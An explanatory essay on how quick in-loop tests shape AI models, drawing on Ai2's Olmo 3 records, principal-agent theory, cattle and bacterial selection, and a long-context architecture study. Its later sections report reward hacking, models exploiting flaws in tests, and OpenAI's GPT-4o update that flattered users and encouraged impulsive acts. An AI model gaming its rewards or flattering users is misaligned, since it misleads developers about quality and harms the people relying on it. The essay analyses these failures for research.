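# Fast evaluations in the AI development loop and their effect on the finished system

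## How AI systems are tested while they are being built

Developers test AI systems repeatedly while building them and use the results to decide which changes to keep. A team building a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, makes hundreds of decisions about training data, network design, training settings and instructions. It judges most of them by a few tests that finish in minutes or hours. Broader tests can take days and cost many thousands of dollars, so the team runs them periodically or shortly before a release.

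The *development loop* is the cycle of changing a system, testing it, and keeping or dropping the change. Its *inner loop* is the part that runs on every change. The *full evaluation* is the broad, slow and costly set of tests. A *gate* is any test whose failure blocks a change or a release.

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In *pre-training*, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the *loss*, which measures how wrong the predictions are. *Post-training* turns this base model into a useful assistant, using example answers and pairs of better and worse answers. It often ends with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

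A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five small models with their intermediate checkpoints, so that outsiders can study how the models learned. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

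### One dataset's way into a model

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that publishes its models along with the data and code behind them. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), which introduces a testing tool, describes the laboratory's own development loop. After every adjustment, the team runs the benchmarks on a new checkpoint, notes the results and checks whether a gain from a small experiment survives in the full training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed record for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Those models are a year old and small beside the leading commercial ones, and *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) mentions a next generation. But the Olmo 3 team published durations, costs and failed attempts, so readers can follow a single change through the project.

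The change was a new dataset, Reddit-to-Flashcards. Ai2's researchers had a language model rewrite discussions from academic parts of Reddit as multiple-choice questions. They planned to use the dataset in midtraining, a short phase after pre-training in which the model being trained reads 100 billion tokens of selected material.

The team began with a small trial, which they call a microanneal. They trained a partly pre-trained model on 5 billion tokens of the new data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they trained another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The new data raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2 and a harder mathematics benchmark from 6.1 to 4.5. The team kept the dataset, which makes up 5.9% of the final mix, and used other sources for mathematics. To find those sources, they ran 80 more microanneals on 25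 candidates and kept five.

For the much larger pre-training mix, the trials were smaller still. The team trained swarms of models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different blend of sources. Models of that size do little better than chance on many benchmarks, so counting right answers reveals almost nothing. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured how probable the model finds the correct answer:

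bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ (length of the answer in bytes)

A lower score in bits per byte is better. For example, a model that gives a ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores one bit per byte. The score changes smoothly long before the model can answer correctly. When the team tried its chosen blend of web topics on larger, billion-parameter models, the average score improved by 0.056 bits per byte. Scores got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but by no more than 0.035.

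The people assembling the mix next put promising datasets through an integration test, a full 100-billion-token run on a complete candidate mix, to see how the datasets behaved together. They also gave the resulting models quick post-training and tested them again, to see whether a better base model made a better assistant. Between the first and fifth rounds, the mathematics average rose from 47.4 to 57.1. The score for filling gaps in computer code rose from 28.4 to 31.9 in the third round, then fell to 29.4 in the fifth.

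During pre-training of the next model, which had 32 billion parameters, the team had only rough readings. A mid-run score depends heavily on the learning rate, the size of the adjustments at each step, and a fair reading requires lowering that rate to zero on a side copy. The team had enough compute to do this for the 7-billion model but not for the larger one, so they averaged the parameters of four neighbouring checkpoints and tested the result. After midtraining, a further phase taught the model to handle long documents, and its mathematics average fell from 69.7 to 61.4. An early small trial with the same proportions of long and short documents had shown a loss of 0.8 points on a selection of benchmarks. The gap is a good reason to check again at full size, though it doesn't amount to a failed forecast, because the two figures cover different tests and different amounts of training.

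In post-training, people read the model's answers as well as its scores. The team trained several versions with different settings, ranked them on benchmarks, and manually asked the best ones a series of questions, which it calls a "vibe test". For the chat model, this test was meant to catch *regressions* (losses of something that worked before) that the benchmarks would miss. For example, varying the maximum answer length in reinforcement learning hardly changed the scores, but the researchers noticed in an internal demo that two of the configurations behaved badly.

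Before release, developers run the full evaluation. At commercial laboratories this usually includes safety tests, such as whether a model would help with a cyberattack, and the model must pass some of these before it can be released. Ai2 set aside four benchmarks and did not run them on Olmo 3 until the release. Because no decision had depended on these *held-back tests*, they gave a fairer measure of the finished model.

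Companies with many users often also run a limited trial, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour or ratings with everyone else's. Lambert, a member of the Olmo 3 team, notes in the course lecture *Lecture 12* that laboratories reserve such trials for qualities that benchmarks cannot measure. Two leading coding models released in the same week of February 2026 had almost equal scores, but the differences that mattered to users, such as behaviour over long tasks, emerged only in use.

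After release, developers judge the model by complaints, ratings and usage records. A company that runs the model on its own servers can restore the old version, as OpenAI did after an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Ai2 cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it can publish a better one. It did so with Olmo 3.1, after 21 more days of reinforcement learning.

The price of a test, and the price of a change of mind, vary enormously along this path:

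| Stage | Who looks at the result | Time and rough cost | What the team can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of one dataset | Researchers working on that dataset | 6 hours; $700 | Everything |
| Test of a whole mix | The team assembling the mix | 2–3 days; $7,000 | Any ingredient |
| Pre-training, 32 billion parameters | The team running the training | 45 days; $2 million | Recent steps, by returning to a checkpoint; a new mix from the start costs the full sum again |
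| Midtraining, 32 billion parameters | The base-model team | 1.5 days; $74,000 | The whole phase, by repeating it |
| Post-training | Post-training researchers | 9 days; up to $440,000 | Any phase, from the checkpoint before it |
| Full evaluation before release | Evaluation and safety staff, managers | Days to weeks; sometimes over $100,000 | The release itself |
| Limited user trial | Product staff and trial users | Days to weeks; mainly staff time and delay | The trial, by switching users back |
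| Monitoring after release | Users, support staff, outside researchers | Open-ended | A hosted version, but not downloaded copies |

The dollar figures for training are illustrative, calculated from the reported speeds or durations at Ai2's price of $2 an hour for one GPU, the type of chip used for training. Those in the top two rows are based on training the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs and exclude the cost of the tests. The $100,000 is Lambert's figure for a thorough run of modern agent benchmarks, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. The remaining entries for the last three stages are rough because practice differs widely between developers.

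### Three ways a test shapes a system

A test can influence the finished model as a reward in training, as a rule for choosing among candidates, and as a score that researchers see every day. These uses differ in *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a system towards higher scores on a test.

A reward acts on the model directly. In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a member of the Olmo 3 team explains how this works for programming. The model writes a program, test cases are run against it, and the outcome becomes a reward that reinforces some tokens and discourages others. Each step moves the parameters towards whatever raises the score, including exploiting flaws in the test. The effect can be large. When the training run behind Olmo 3.1 was extended from 750 steps to 2,300, the score on IFBench, a benchmark of precise instructions, rose from 47.6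 to 68.1. The training did not include the IFBench questions, but it did reward the model for obeying similar instructions. Over the same steps, the score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1, a drop about four times the 1.2 points by which AlpacaEval scores typically vary between repeated runs.

A test used only to choose among candidates does not change them. Ai2 trained four versions of its reasoning model with different learning rates in the first phase of post-training, and choosing among them could not produce behaviour that none of the four had. But a test has more influence on the result when there are more candidates. To find its pre-training mix, the team fitted a formula to the results of the small models and used a computer to search for the blend with the best predicted scores. When the team instead used tests that emphasised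 question answering, mathematics or coding, the same search produced a blend that favoured the emphasised ability.

Daily evaluation scores affect the model through researchers' decisions. Lambert reports that laboratories "hillclimb" on about 50 prioritised evaluations, meaning that they make a series of small changes and keep those that raise the scores. Daily scores are the weakest of the three influences on any single decision, because a researcher can ignore an absurd result. They are also the broadest, since they affect which datasets researchers build and which abilities they reward. The Olmo 3 team prioritised benchmarks in science, medicine, mathematics and code, and emphasised science and mathematics in its data. Ettinger and colleagues blame that emphasis for a slight decline on general-knowledge benchmarks. The ranking by strength is a judgement about how each influence works,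 and it can change over a long project, because hundreds of small choices guided by the same few scores may change a model more than a short period of reinforcement learning.

In all three cases, the test is a *proxy*, or stand-in, for the *target property*, which is what the developer wants the finished system to have. If the target property is the ability to explain mathematics correctly to a student, the proxy might be the share of GSM8K problems on which the final number is right. A *fast measure* is a quick, cheap proxy that developers use in the inner loop because the target property is slow or expensive to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to guide their decisions. For example, a model can get better at producing the right final number without getting better at explaining the mathematics.

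Goodhart's law concerns properties that a team measures, even if badly. An *unmeasured property* is one that matters but that no inner-loop test checks, such as whether a model flatters its users or stays accurate late in a long conversation. Such a property can get worse while every inner-loop test score improves.

A team with limited time and money must choose which properties to check on every change and which can wait, because running every test on every change could be too expensive. For example, a hypothetical $100,000 evaluation after each of Ai2's 80 mathematics trials would cost $8 million in total. Ai2 estimates the cost of all 56 days of training and testing its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million.

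## What selecting on a few measures does to everything else

An unmeasured property may fall, stay level or rise while test scores improve. Two simple models help predict which. One, from economics, treats development as dividing limited effort among several tasks. The other, from animal and plant breeding, treats it as repeated selection among candidates. Most of the evidence for and against these models comes from outside AI.

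### Dividing effort among tasks

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party (the principal, such as an employer) depends on the work of another (the agent, such as an employee) but can observe only part of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended the theory to agents with several tasks. They start from a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speech and writing.

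In the model, the teacher decides how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. The employer gets a noisy measurement of task 1 (basic skills), cannot measure task 2 (higher-order thinking) at all, and pays a bonus in proportion to the measured result. The best bonus rate for the employer is

bonus rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + allowance for risk)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₂₂ is how quickly task 2 gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The allowance for risk grows with the noise in the measurement and with the teacher's dislike of an uncertain income.

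Rewarding a measured task doesn't always harm the unmeasured ones. The effect depends on C₁₂, which is how extra effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, for example for hours in the school day, and the employer should offer a smaller bonus. The best bonus can even be zero or negative for a task that the employer values. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks help each other, and a larger bonus for basic skills also encourages the teaching of higher-order thinking.

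When tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom find two remedies. The employer can pay a fixed wage, which works because most people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. For example, a homeowner can easily measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not how carefully the builder works. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, any bonus for punctuality is a mistake. The employer can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones.

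Companies' pay practices fit this theory fairly well. Among makers of electronic components, the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no performance pay. But these facts are about how companies set incentives, so they are only indirect evidence that workers had moved their effort.

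Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI. The developer is the principal, the AI model is the agent, and the tests or reward scores take the place of the bonus. Their main result rests on four axioms:

- The quality of the output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are.
- The model's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
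- The model has finite resources to divide among the dimensions.

They then assume that the trained model behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its qualities. The weights, which they call effective weights, are

measured property: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

unmeasured property: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is how much the developer values the property and r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aims, which training may also have instilled. Wang and Huang prove that if each property shows diminishing returns to effort, the unmeasured ones get less effort than under the best allocation, and the developer gets less total value. This happens because unmeasured properties have the lowest effective weight relative to their true value, so a fixed budget of effort shifts away from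 them.

An illustrative example gives a sense of the size. Suppose the developer values four properties equally, the tests measure two of them with a reward weight of 1, and the level of each property equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is to spend 25% of the effort on each. The actual result depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Effort on each measured property | Effort on each unmeasured property | Level of each unmeasured property (ideal = 100%) | Total value (ideal = 100%) |
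|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 22% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 2% | 28% | 83% |

In the bottom row, the two unmeasured properties have fallen to 28% of their ideal level, yet the total has lost only a sixth of its value because the two measured properties are 39% above theirs. An average over many qualities can therefore hide a severe loss in one of them. Adding a third test with the same reward weight raises the total to 92% of the ideal but lowers the one remaining unmeasured property from 28% to 23%.

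The theorem compares the result with an ideal allocation, whereas *erosion* means a decline relative to an earlier version of the same system. With λ and the weights unchanged, a larger budget raises every property in the model, including the unmeasured ones. At λ = 0.8, a budget 13 times as large would give each unmeasured property the effort it would get in the ideal allocation of the original budget. A team whose budget grows quickly could therefore give a property far less effort than the ideal allocation would and still improve it with every release. Erosion would follow if the tests' influence grew faster than the budget. If λ rose from 0.5 to 0.8, for instance, the budget would have to grow about fivefold to keep the effort on an unmeasured property from falling.

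The budget is harder to identify than a teacher's working day. Wang and Huang mean the computation a model uses to produce its answers, but it is unclear how far accuracy and politeness, for example, compete for it. Competition for the developers' limited staff and training tokens is easier to see. Ai2's flashcard trial, in which a gain in general knowledge came with a small loss in mathematics, may be an example.

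The proof also leaves out spill-over, in which effort on one property improves another. Careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, even if the tests check only accuracy. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion but say it persists as long as some unmeasured properties are imperfectly linked to the measured ones. That seems too strong, because in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the result can reverse when work on each task helps the other enough.

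### How far the distortion is structural

Wang and Huang's larger claim is that reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting gaps in the evaluation, is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already urged researchers to treat badly specified rewards as a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering. It compared rewards to employment contracts, which cannot cover every situation either.

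The claim is right that distortion follows mathematically, whatever the training algorithm, if the tests give no weight to some properties, the budget is fixed, the properties are independent and the tests have any influence. But the four axioms alone do not imply distortion, because an evaluation can have fewer dimensions than the output and still respond to all of them. For example, a model that maximised a single overall rating reflecting the four properties in the right proportions would divide its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang object that a single score allows improvement in only one direction, which is true but harmless if that direction is the right one. The distortion comes from the extra assumption that the tests ignore some properties altogether. Real tests often do, but a developer can investigate how many they ignore, and which, and change this.

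The distortion can be small even though it is inevitable. At λ = 0.1 in the example, it reduces the total value by about 0.1%. A developer therefore needs an estimate of λ to judge from the theorem whether to worry. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

Wang and Huang also offer a distortion index to predict which properties will suffer. It divides a property's effective weight by its true weight. For a reward model (a model trained to score answers), a developer could calculate the reward weights directly from the network and ask experts for the true ones. Wang and Huang state that, when all properties respond to effort in the same way, a measured property with an index above 1 gets too much effort and one with an index below 1 gets too little. The illustrative example contradicts this: if the reward weights are 0.8 instead of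 1, both measured properties have an index of 0.84, yet each receives 47% of the effort, far above the ideal 25%. The effort a property receives depends on how its index compares with the others, so the index may still be useful for ranking properties of equal value.

Wang and Huang leave experimental tests to future work. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) implements a version of the index in software for inspecting reward models, but its experiments concern other tools in the package. They do not test whether models trained on a reward neglect the properties the index picks out.

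A fifth axiom concerns AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one property to check, such as whether the agent uses it correctly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If each adds exactly one and one in five pairs interact, 10 tools bring 19 properties and 40 tools bring 196. A team that writes one test per tool would then cover 53% of the properties with 10 tools but only 20% with 40. These figures are illustrative, but the number of pairs does grow faster than the number of tools, which is a good reason to expect more gaps in tests of agents. The harm may not grow as fast, since many of the extra properties may be trivial or closely related.

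### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result closer to erosion, meaning loss compared with the starting point. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and a person prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing without limit. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising it for as long as it can. If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine can score higher by taking resources from any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum.

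Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but puts only revenue and engagement into the objective. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two attributes at 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then declines. If no attribute can fall below zero, the process ends with revenue and engagement at 7.1, the other two at zero and a total of 14.1, well below the start. A designer who compared the objective with the true total early on would have seen both rising.

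The strongest theorem shows that optimising any fixed objective that omits something the person values can leave them arbitrarily badly off. It requires that any large enough change to the world be either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. If an attribute cannot fall below a tolerable level, the damage is limited. The model also assumes that the optimiser runs to the end and that nothing else leads it to preserve what the objective omits. These assumptions fit a long reinforcement learning run against a fixed reward better than a few weeks of choosing among datasets.

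Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard if nobody has listed them. The other is to update the objective from time to time so that it always contains the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, those are the attributes in shortest supply, so revenue and engagement were the right objective only until all four attributes reached 5. The proof guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources, it moves slowly relative to the person's checks, and each check covers all the attributes, including the omitted ones. In the development loop, a few fast measures can be enough between full evaluations, as long as the team uses the full results to replace or reweight those measures.

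Including every attribute in the objective does not completely solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that the philosopher Neth had criticised the earlier model for considering only objectives that leave attributes out. Cross and colleagues examine objectives that include every attribute but weight them wrongly. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it values the number of meals too highly, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. More generally, they show that for every efficient compromise between the attributes, however much people dislike it, some objective of this kind leads to it. This proves only that harmful weightings exist, and they acknowledge that how often training would produce one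 is an open question.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Teams often do something simpler than allocate effort. They try several changes, keep the one with the best score and repeat. Suppose a team tries n changes in each round, and each change has some side effect on a property that the fast measure doesn't cover. If scores and side effects together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected change in the unmeasured property per round is

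expected change = μ + ρ × σ × i(n)

- μ is the average side effect of a candidate change.
- σ is the standard deviation of the side effects, a measure of how much they vary between candidates.
- ρ is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between a candidate's side effect and its score on the fast measure.
- i(n) is how far the best of n candidates stands above the average on the fast measure, in standard deviations. It is 0 for one candidate, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

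The winner is i(n) standard deviations above the mean on the fast measure and, on average, ρ × i(n) standard deviations above the mean on the unmeasured property.

Breeders have long used almost the same formula. When a farmer breeds only from the cows that give the most milk, other traits change too if they share genes with milk yield. ICBF (2015), an Irish cattle-breeding organisation, gives the usual name for this, correlated response to selection. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, derives its size:

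correlated response = i × h × r × σ

Here i is the intensity of selection, h is the accuracy with which an animal's measured trait reveals its genetic value, r is the genetic correlation between the two traits, and σ is the standard deviation of genetic values for the second trait. The product of h and r corresponds to ρ, so noise in a fast measure moves ρ closer to zero, whether ρ is positive or negative. The breeders' formula has no μ because it describes only the response to selection. The version for the development loop needs μ because changes to software can do harm on average even without selection.

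Walsh warns that a correlation between animals' visible traits can mislead, because selecting for one trait may increase, decrease or not affect the other, depending on the genes. Similarly, two benchmark scores may rise together across many finished models because the newer models are larger, even though the individual changes that improve one score make the other worse. The ρ in the formula is the correlation across the candidate changes a team is choosing between. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar warning about proxies in general, but adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation.

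For illustration, suppose that the average side effect is a loss of 0.2 points (μ = −0.2), that side effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the team goes through 50 rounds. The expected total change in the unmeasured property is then:

| Candidates per round | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | −10 points | −10 points | −10 points |
| 2 | −14.2 | −10 | −5.8 |
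| 10 | −21.5 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 100 | −28.8 | −10 | +8.8 |

In the middle column, selection does no harm, and the whole loss comes from accepting 50 changes that are slightly bad on average. In the outer columns, selection amplifies whatever relationship exists. With ten candidates per round, the untested property holds steady at ρ = 0.26 and improves above that. With two candidates, the break-even point is 0.71. Going from ten candidates to a hundred increases the loss at ρ = −0.3 by only about a third, because each additional candidate adds less to the expected maximum.

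These figures are averages, and a single project can differ from them. At ρ = +0.3 with ten candidates, the total change over 50 rounds has an expected value of +1.5 points and a standard deviation of about 3.4, so the property has about a one-in-three chance of ending lower than it started. The formula also treats μ and ρ as constant and the effects of successive changes as additive. In a real project, developers may run out of changes that improve every property and be left with those that improve one at another's expense.

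Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves an AI counterpart for a common training method. A model produces many answers, a test picks out the successful ones, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. If the test is a proxy for the real goal, the immediate gain on the real goal, compared with the gain from using a faithful test of it, is

relative gain = (discriminating power of the proxy ÷ discriminating power of the faithful test) × correlation

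Discriminating power is how much the chance of success varies between the model's possible actions, relative to the average chance. A proxy with twice the discriminating power of the faithful test and a correlation of 0.6 with the goal would therefore produce 1.2 times the gain. In Russo's simulated example, a program chooses among 100 options, 99 with an average payoff of 0.5 and one with an average of 0.9. Counting only high payoffs as successes helps at first, because the best option reliably passes. But if the threshold is too high, the successes come mainly from options whose payoffs vary widely and are occasionally very high, and the result is worse than no training. Like the breeders' formula, Russo's theorem shows that a fast measure can be useful without being faithful, and that selecting on a measure negatively correlated with the goal moves the system away from it. Training differs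 from selection in other ways that matter for safety tests, which a later section covers.

### Trade-off and neglect

In the formula, the other property can decline in two ways. In a *trade-off*, changes that raise the fast measure tend to lower the other property, so ρ is negative. In *neglect*, changes damage the property for reasons unrelated to the fast measure, and nobody removes the damage, so μ is negative. Biologists have studied both for decades, and two long records show how they differ.

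American Holstein cattle show a clear trade-off between milk yield and fertility. According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, annual milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms per cow. Fertility fell almost linearly over the same period, and by the end a cow took about 30 days longer to conceive. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota had kept one group of cows without selection and another, under the same conditions, that it selected for milk. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected group. That group served as a *frozen reference*, an old version kept for comparison, and its stability suggests that μ was close to zero and that selection caused the decline in fertility.

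The correlation behind this decline may have been weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites genetic correlations of −0.15 and −0.18 between milk protein production and two measures of fertility, though other studies found stronger ones. Breeders knew that fertility might suffer but wrongly expected better management to compensate, according to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*. Fertility has risen since about 2000. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes this partly to better management and partly to adding fertility and health to the breeding goals.

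The evidence for neglect comes from bacteria. Since 1988, a laboratory experiment has maintained 12 populations of *E. coli* with glucose as their only sugar. Selection therefore favours rapid growth on glucose, and the ability to live on other nutrients corresponds to the unmeasured properties. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) compared how fast samples from these populations and their ancestors grew on a range of other nutrients. After 20,000 generations, growth had become faster in 165 cases and slower in 99. After 50,000 generations, it was faster than the ancestors' in only 119 cases and slower in 167.

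Most of the later losses occurred in populations that had developed a defect in DNA repair, which can make mutations about 100 times as frequent. In the populations with normal mutation rates, gains still outnumbered losses by 80 to 52 after 50,000 generations. Leiby and Marx conclude that the losses came mainly from accumulated mutations that made no difference on glucose but did damage elsewhere. Trade-offs occurred as well, and all the populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on. Only experiments with individual mutations could settle the cause of each loss. *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of such research, adds that the relative importance of mutation accumulation and trade-offs may differ between environments.

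The bacteria also show how an unmeasured property can improve. Many of the early mutations that helped on glucose were useful in general. *The Origins of Specialization* describes a bacterium from the early part of the experiment with five beneficial mutations, which did relatively better than its ancestor on 171 counts and worse on 32. Those figures come from a quick test of respiration, a kind of test that Leiby and Marx found to be a poor guide to growth. In their samples, respiration on glucose had fallen although growth on glucose had clearly improved. An earlier team had used the same kind of test at 20,000 generations and concluded that trade-offs were causing widespread losses. But the conclusion about early mutations doesn't depend on the quick test, because populations of that early bacterium also gained fitness more often than they lost it in direct comparisons across several environments.

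In the selection formula, a neglected property improves if ρ × σ × i(n) is larger than the average damage. In the effort model, it improves if the tasks help each other enough or if the budget grows fast enough. In an AI system, the neglected properties most likely to improve are those that share most of their causes with a measured one. A change that makes a model better at writing programs in one language will probably help with a similar language, even if no test covers it. There is less reason to expect the same change to make the model more willing to admit that it doesn't know something.

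A development team has to give up more progress on the fast measure to repair side effects that come from a trade-off than those that come from neglect. In the illustrative case with ten candidates per round, suppose the team runs the slow test on all ten, discards the five with the worst side effects and picks the best remaining score. Under pure neglect (ρ = 0), this turns the expected loss of 10 points over 50 rounds into a gain of about 8, and the team gives up a quarter of its progress on the fast measure. Under a trade-off with ρ = −0.3, the team gives up about 40% of that progress for a gain of roughly 5 points. Either way it needs 500 slow tests, which few teams could run.

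To find out which situation it is in, the team could run the slow test in only a few rounds, on every candidate, including the rejected ones, because the correlation is hard to estimate from the winners alone. With 50 candidates and a fairly precise slow test, the team would know the average side effect in the example to within about 0.14 points either way, enough to distinguish a loss of 0.2 from no loss. It would know the correlation only to within about 0.3, so it couldn't be sure whether a value near zero was positive or negative. This makes neglect easier to detect than a mild trade-off, even though a trade-off can do more damage over many rounds of strong selection.

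## Cases in which untested properties got worse

Most public evidence that untested properties of AI systems get worse comes from companies that investigated a fault after users complained. Controlled experiments are rarer, and the best one concerns a model's ability to work with long documents, which developers usually cannot test until late in training.

### Long documents

Developers teach a model to handle long documents near the end of training, in a phase called context extension. They choose the architecture (the layout of the network) much earlier, using tests on short texts. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues examined what developers can miss by working in this order. They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then on 10 billion tokens of long documents.

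The models differ mainly in four choices about *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one:

- QK normalisation rescales the numbers that attention compares, which makes training more stable.
- Grouped-query attention makes several parts of the mechanism share stored data, so the finished model needs less memory.
- Sliding windows limit three of every four layers to the latest 4,096 tokens, which saves computation.
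- A shorter training length, 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192, makes pre-training cheaper.

All four have appeared in well-known model families. Yet after context extension, the worst model scored 29.9 and the best 56.4 on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks such as answering questions and ranking search results. The inputs were about 32,000 tokens long.

The usual tests gave little warning. R² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to another quantity accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all):

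| Known before context extension | R² with the final HELMET score |
|---|---|
| Average of 16 standard in-loop benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Loss at the end of pre-training | 0.29 |
| HELMET with inputs of about 8,000 tokens | 0.32 |
| Best predictor among 11 samples of unseen text | 0.39 |
| Number of the four choices present in the design | 0.67 |

Counting the choices worked best because their effects compound. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a design without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in designs that already had it. When the published scores are grouped by number of choices, the one model with none scored 54.4, and the averages are 52.1 for models with one, 46.6 for those with two and 36.3 for those with three. The two models with all four averaged 38.4, slightly better than those with three, perhaps because sliding windows and a short training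 length restrict the model in overlapping ways.

A team that tested each choice alone could therefore have accepted several of them, believing they were harmless. The 1.1-point loss is smaller than the typical variation from chance. When Bertsch and colleagues repeated a run with different random starting values, its long-document scores moved by an average of 7.7% of the full range, or about 2 points. QK normalisation is an exception, since adding it to the design of Meta's Llama 3, along with a related change in the order of operations, lowered scores by 3.8 points.

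Ai2 had made some of these choices in its own model, Olmo 3. Its researchers had noticed that Olmo 3 was harder to extend to long documents than Llama 3, but they could not tell whether data or design was responsible because Meta had not disclosed its training data. With the data held constant, the Llama 3 design scored 52.4 and the Olmo 3 design scored 47.5.

More training on long documents did not repair the damage. After 50 billion tokens of it, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama design had after 1 billion. But the problem was visible early. The researchers tried a 10-billion-token extension on two designs at several points in a long pre-training run. The same design was ahead each time, and the gap was fairly steady from 140 billion tokens onwards, 7% of the way to the last trial at 2 trillion. Such an extension uses as many tokens as one of Ai2's $700 dataset trials,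 although long documents cost somewhat more to process.

The experiment compares separate designs rather than following one system through successive changes, so it demonstrates how erosion could happen without recording a case of it. The low R² of the in-loop benchmarks may partly reflect how close together the scores were. Their averages all lay between about 0.67 and 0.70 bits per byte, a range narrow enough for chance to matter a great deal. New random starting values could move a short-text score by up to 58% of the range across all the models. The same benchmarks might separate models that differ more, but they would have been almost useless to a team choosing among these 26 designs.

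### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when developers tested them separately, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

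OpenAI tested the combined model rather than only testing changes one at a time. Its offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, with generally good results. Its safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. In a limited trial, users seemed to like the new version.

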